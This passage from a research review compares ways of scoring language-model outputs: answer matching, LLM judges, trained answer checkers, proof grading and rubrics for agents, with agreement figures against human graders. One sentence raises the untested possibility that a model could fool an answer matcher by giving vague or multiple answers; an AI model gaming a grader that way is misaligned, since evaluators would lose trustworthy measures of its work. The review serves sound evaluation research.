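| DeepSeek-V3 as judge, without the known answer | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, with the known answer | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3, with the known answer | 0.98 |

When both were given the correct answer, a model about 400 times smaller than DeepSeek-V3 judged almost as well as DeepSeek-V3. It judged far better than DeepSeek-V3 did without the answer. Qwen2.5 solved about half the problems, so a π of 0.72 means that roughly one verdict in seven was wrong. Even a perfect matcher would probably have a π slightly below 1, because Math-Verify rejects some correct answers.

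Judging each option separately gave an accuracy of about 50%, close to the 52% from matching. But the two methods often gave credit for different problems (π = 0.43), so a plausible average score does not show that the individual verdicts are right.

Multiple choice is easier partly because the options contain clues. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question, and it got 41% on MMLU-Pro, where guessing gives 10%.

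They also removed the options from MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and had people grade 800 answers to each benchmark by four leading models. The analysis covers the questions that both graders considered specific enough to have one right answer, 493 from MMLU-Pro and 126 from GPQA-Diamond. The best matchers agreed with a human grader about as closely as two human graders agreed with each other. Judges without the known answer did worse, and more than 80% of the errors DeepSeek-V3 and o4-mini made as such judges came from accepting wrong answers.

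The human graders also worked from the known answers, which gives matching some advantage in this comparison. If a known answer is wrong, the person and the matcher will make the same mistake.

Changing the method also changed the rankings. When models had to write their own answers on GPQA-Diamond, WizardLM 2 dropped sharply, while GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku were among those that climbed.

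Chandak and colleagues did not test whether a model could fool the matcher by giving a vague answer or several answers at once. Matching also works poorly when a question has many valid answers. If a task asks for any graph that contains a cycle, a program can check for one, but comparing the graph with one stored example may be harder and can reject a valid answer.

### Trained answer checkers

A small model trained specifically for matching can be cheaper than a general one. In *xVerify*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained 14 such checkers, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on responses by 15 models to questions from 17 benchmarks. GPT-4o labelled the responses twice, and people then checked the labels for two test sets, one from the same benchmarks as the training data and the other from seven new ones.

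In *CompassVerifier*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a competing checker and built a harder test, VerifierBench. They started with more than 1.3 million responses, discarded those on which three smaller models agreed, and then set aside those on which DeepSeek-V3 gave the same verdict with several prompts. People labelled the remaining cases, most of which went into the test.

The table gives accuracy on mathematics answers, with F1 in brackets. F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are right with the share of right answers that the checker accepts.

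| Checker | xVerify test, familiar benchmarks (%) | xVerify test, new benchmarks (%) | VerifierBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Verify | 86.7 (82.6) | 87.7 (64.2) | not reported |
| GPT-4o | 95.8 (95.3) | 94.8 (87.9) | 63.9 (34.9) |
| xVerify, 0.5 billion parameters | 94.6 (93.7) | 91.9 (80.0) | 61.7 (42.6) |
| CompassVerifier, 32 billion parameters | not reported | not reported | 84.1 (80.8) |

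Accuracy is higher than F1 on the new benchmarks because most of the mathematics answers were wrong. A different rule-based checker had an accuracy of 80% and an F1 of 12% on these answers, which is possible only if at most about a fifth of them were right. A checker that rejected every answer would therefore also have had high accuracy.

Scores on VerifierBench are low largely because it selects disputed answers. In an ordinary evaluation, most answers are easier to check, so GPT-4o's error rate should be much closer to 5% than to 36%. Disputed answers still matter if one model produces more of them than another.

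CompassVerifier probably also benefits from training on data collected in the same way as the test. Its lead is smaller on the hard part of VerifyBench, another team's test, where its largest version scored 89.7% across all subjects, compared with 83.2% for an 8-billion-parameter xVerify and 81.8% for DeepSeek-V3.

Some errors come from misreading the question. If a problem asks for an expression in simplified form, an equivalent but unsimplified answer should fail, yet language models and algebra tools often accept it. When a question has several valid answers and asks for only one, a checker may wrongly reject a response that doesn't list them all. Answers that consist of a sequence were especially difficult to judge, and none of the similarly sized models that Liu and colleagues compared with CompassVerifier scored above 40% F1 on them.

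### Comparing 54 judges with human graders

Answers in ordinary language can also deserve partial credit. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 models as judges of 1,994 responses to questions from six collections, including questions about technical and corporate documents. Three people compared each response with the correct answer and gave it 0, 0.5 or 1. Each model's score for a response was the average of two, one given with the correct answer shown first and the other with the response shown first.

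Of the 54 models, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score. But a judge can correlate perfectly with people while scoring every answer 0.3 too low. Han and colleagues therefore also calculated each model's kappa with each person, and compared the model's average with the average kappa between people, which was 0.801. They put 27 models in the top tier, 23 of them within one standard deviation of the human average and four more than one standard deviation above it.

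The cutoff is imprecise because the standard deviation comes from only three pairs of people. Qwen2.5 32B passed with a kappa of 0.753, and Qwen3 4B failed with 0.749.

Surprisingly, Llama 3 70B reached 0.811, while the newer GPT-4o and the chat version of GPT-5 reached only 0.728 and 0.720. The newer models may have been stricter or more lenient than the annotators, and the study does not establish whose scores were right. It also includes no mathematics or code benchmark, so it is weak evidence for choosing a checker for either.

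### Right answers with wrong proofs

Many mathematical problems ask for a proof and have no short answer to match. Others have a short answer that a model can reach by faulty reasoning. *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains 5,062 proofs by six models. Thirteen judges, all former contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad or finalists in their countries' selection, marked the proofs correct or incorrect.

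Dekoninck and colleagues took 112 problems with a final answer, kept only the solutions that got it right, and had the judges assess the reasoning. Requiring a correct proof as well as a correct answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8% and o3's by almost 30%. Two models with the same high score under answer matching could therefore differ by around 20 points when their proofs are also graded.

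Luong and colleagues compared the two abilities on separate sets of olympiad problems. A language model checked 400 short answers, and experts graded 60 proofs per model from 0 to 7. The table gives some of the 2025 results as percentages of the available points.

| Model | Short answers | Basic proofs | Advanced proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Deep Think, IMO version | 80.0 | 89.0 | 65.7 |
| Grok 4 | 73.1 | 46.7 | 18.6 |
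| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 71.8 | 83.8 | 37.6 |
| o4-mini, high effort | 67.9 | 37.6 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5 | 65.6 | 59.0 | 20.0 |
| o3 | 61.1 | 54.8 | 20.5 |

Grok 4 was 12 points ahead of o3 on short answers but 8 points behind on basic proofs. Across the 13 models with both scores, the Spearman correlation between short answers and basic proofs is 0.88. Among the seven that scored between 60% and 75% on short answers, it is 0.39, though seven models are too few for a precise estimate. The short-answer and proof problems also differ, so not all of the disagreement comes from the need to write a proof.

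### How well models grade proofs

Dekoninck and colleagues found that GPT-5 agreed with the human verdict on 90.8% of proofs, about as often as two human judges agreed with each other (90.4%). An open model with 8 billion parameters reached 88.1% after training on the corpus. Using a model to rank several attempts at the same problem raised the share of selected proofs that were correct from 26% to 47%.

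Luong and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a reference solution and grading guidelines. For public models, its grades correlated with the experts' grades at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The correlation was 0.87 for a larger group of internal models. These figures compare the models' overall scores, in which errors on individual proofs partly cancel. Luong and colleagues still used expert grades for their main results.

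Partial credit is harder to grade. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, took correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and inserted errors that should lower the grade by particular numbers of points. Two experts graded the resulting 48 solutions from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and grades within one point of each other 85% of the time.

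Ospanov and colleagues measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which counts a four-point disagreement 16 times as much as a one-point disagreement. The experts scored 0.76. When the prompt included the reference solution and marking scheme, every model scored below 0.70. When it included neither, the best model scored 0.53.

Several models gave grades that were too high. The table shows their kappa and how many points too high they graded on average, using the most frequent grade from 16 attempts. The last two columns show the results with MABGrader, the researchers' method. It has a model argue for each possible grade, rates how fair the arguments are, and uses more attempts on the grades that look most promising.

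| Model | Kappa | Points too high | Kappa, MABGrader | Points too high, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.66 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.45 | 1.38 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.30 | 1.81 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 2.15 | 0.35 | 0.20 |

Gemini and Qwen improved a lot with MABGrader, while DeepSeek hardly changed. The test is small, and deliberately inserted errors may be harder to spot than the errors models usually make. Gemini 3 Pro dates from 2025, so the best current models may grade better. The results are consistent with GPT-5's 90.8%, because deciding whether a proof is correct is easier than deciding whether it deserves two points or four.

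A good marking scheme can help a model grade, but it does not guarantee good grading. In *RefGrader*, Mahdavi, Mahdavinia and colleagues (2025) had models derive a separate scheme for each problem from reference solutions, which brought their grades closer to human ones. In *When LLMs Help -- and Hurt -- Teaching Assistants in Proof-Based Courses* (2026), o3-mini had both the grading rubric and the instructor's solution. It agreed with a graduate assistant on every submission for one part of the assignment, but on only 33% for another part, where two human assistants agreed on 93%.

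### Rubrics for agents

A rubric is a written list of requirements that a judge marks one by one. It is useful when a task has no single correct output but has parts that someone can check. *Agent-ValueBench* (2026) compares a model's marks with those of three psychologists on 1,080 rubric items from agents' work. The model and the psychologists agreed exactly on 91.8% of the items. In the most common disagreement, the psychologists gave a partly met requirement one point out of two and the model gave it two.

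*Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) finds that marking several items in one prompt saves money but lowers accuracy. A majority vote over repeated judgments improves reliability, but each extra vote helps less than the one before.

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha et al., 2026) tested judges on 3,808 workflows in which an agent has to call software tools in a suitable order. Each workflow has a known correct sequence of calls and three versions of the user's request, each vaguer than the last. Five models attempted the tasks. Six judges then scored each attempt 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four criteria: the choice of tools, the structure of the tool inputs, the order of the calls and coverage of the request.

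A program marked the same four criteria against the known sequence. Verma and colleagues measured how close each judge's marks were to the program's. If the program gave 0.8 and the judge gave 1, for example, the judge's alignment was 80%. This measure is more forgiving than counting correct verdicts.

Verma and colleagues report that, without the known sequence, all six judges converged on 77% to 82% on the hard requests, regardless of size. They describe this as a limit that a stronger judge can't overcome. However, their full results range from 69% to 85%, depending mainly on which model did the task.

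The scoring may also help explain the convergence. The prompt set full marks as the default, and a judge that always gave full marks would have an alignment equal to the agent's own average score. Judges that rarely depart from the default will therefore look similar, and their alignment will rise with the quality of the agent. When Verma and colleagues changed the default to 0.5, alignment rose by one point or less for the three strongest agents, but by 4.1 and 5.6 points for the two weakest. The shared ceiling may therefore reflect this task and prompt more than the limits of judges in general.

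A rubric that asked for a separate mark on each criterion improved alignment by 4.8 to 6.5 points over a free-form assessment when Qwen3 32B judged Llama 3.3 70B with the known sequence in its prompt. With another judge and agent, the rubric improved alignment by 3.9 points on easy requests but did slightly worse than the free-form prompt on hard ones. Reasoning before the verdict changed QwQ-32B's alignment by at most 0.3 points.

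Giving judges the known sequence of calls did not always help either. It lowered alignment by an average of 1.5 points for GPT-5.4 and 3.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Verma and colleagues attribute this to judges penalising calls made in a different order that would have worked equally well. That explanation seems incomplete, because the program also compares the calls with the stored order.

They also replaced the correct sequence with one from an unrelated task. On hard requests, Gemini's alignment was 78.9% with either sequence and 84.6% with none. Verma and colleagues take this as evidence that Gemini relied too heavily on the reference. But a judge that really followed an unrelated sequence should have rejected almost everything, so the presence of any reference may simply have made Gemini stricter. (The paper's main results give Gemini 82.2% with the correct sequence, so the exact match between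 the two conditions is uncertain.)

The program is an imperfect standard. One person checked 120 workflows and agreed with it on 92.7% of the marks overall, but on only 82.5% of the marks for the structure of inputs, where the program penalised extra inputs that were valid. A judge that correctly accepts such inputs can therefore lose alignment with the program.

### Choosing a method for each kind of task

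Many requests need more than one of these methods. If a user asks for a program and an explanation for beginners, tests can score the program and a rubric can score the explanation. The table lists a scoring method for each common kind of task. If people label a sample of the judge's verdicts, an evaluator can use those labels to correct for the judge's error rates.

| Task | Scoring method | Main error | Check |
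|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | A rule, followed by a language model that compares rejected answers with the known one | Right answers in an unusual form count as wrong | Have a person review samples of rejected and accepted answers from each model |
| Code with tests | Run the program on hidden tests | Wrong programs pass because no test exposes the fault | Run the tests on programs already known to be right or wrong |
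| Proof | Expert grading, or a model with a reference solution and marking scheme | Flawed or incomplete proofs get too much credit | Have two experts grade a sample, and compare grades proof by proof |
| Open-ended writing | Pairwise judging in both orders, with length or style control | Presentation or the judge's own preferences decide close cases | Repeat with an unrelated judge and compare both with human votes |
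| Mixed request | Separate scores for the checkable parts and the rest | A single mark lets a good explanation hide a wrong result | See whether the ranking changes when only the checkable parts count |
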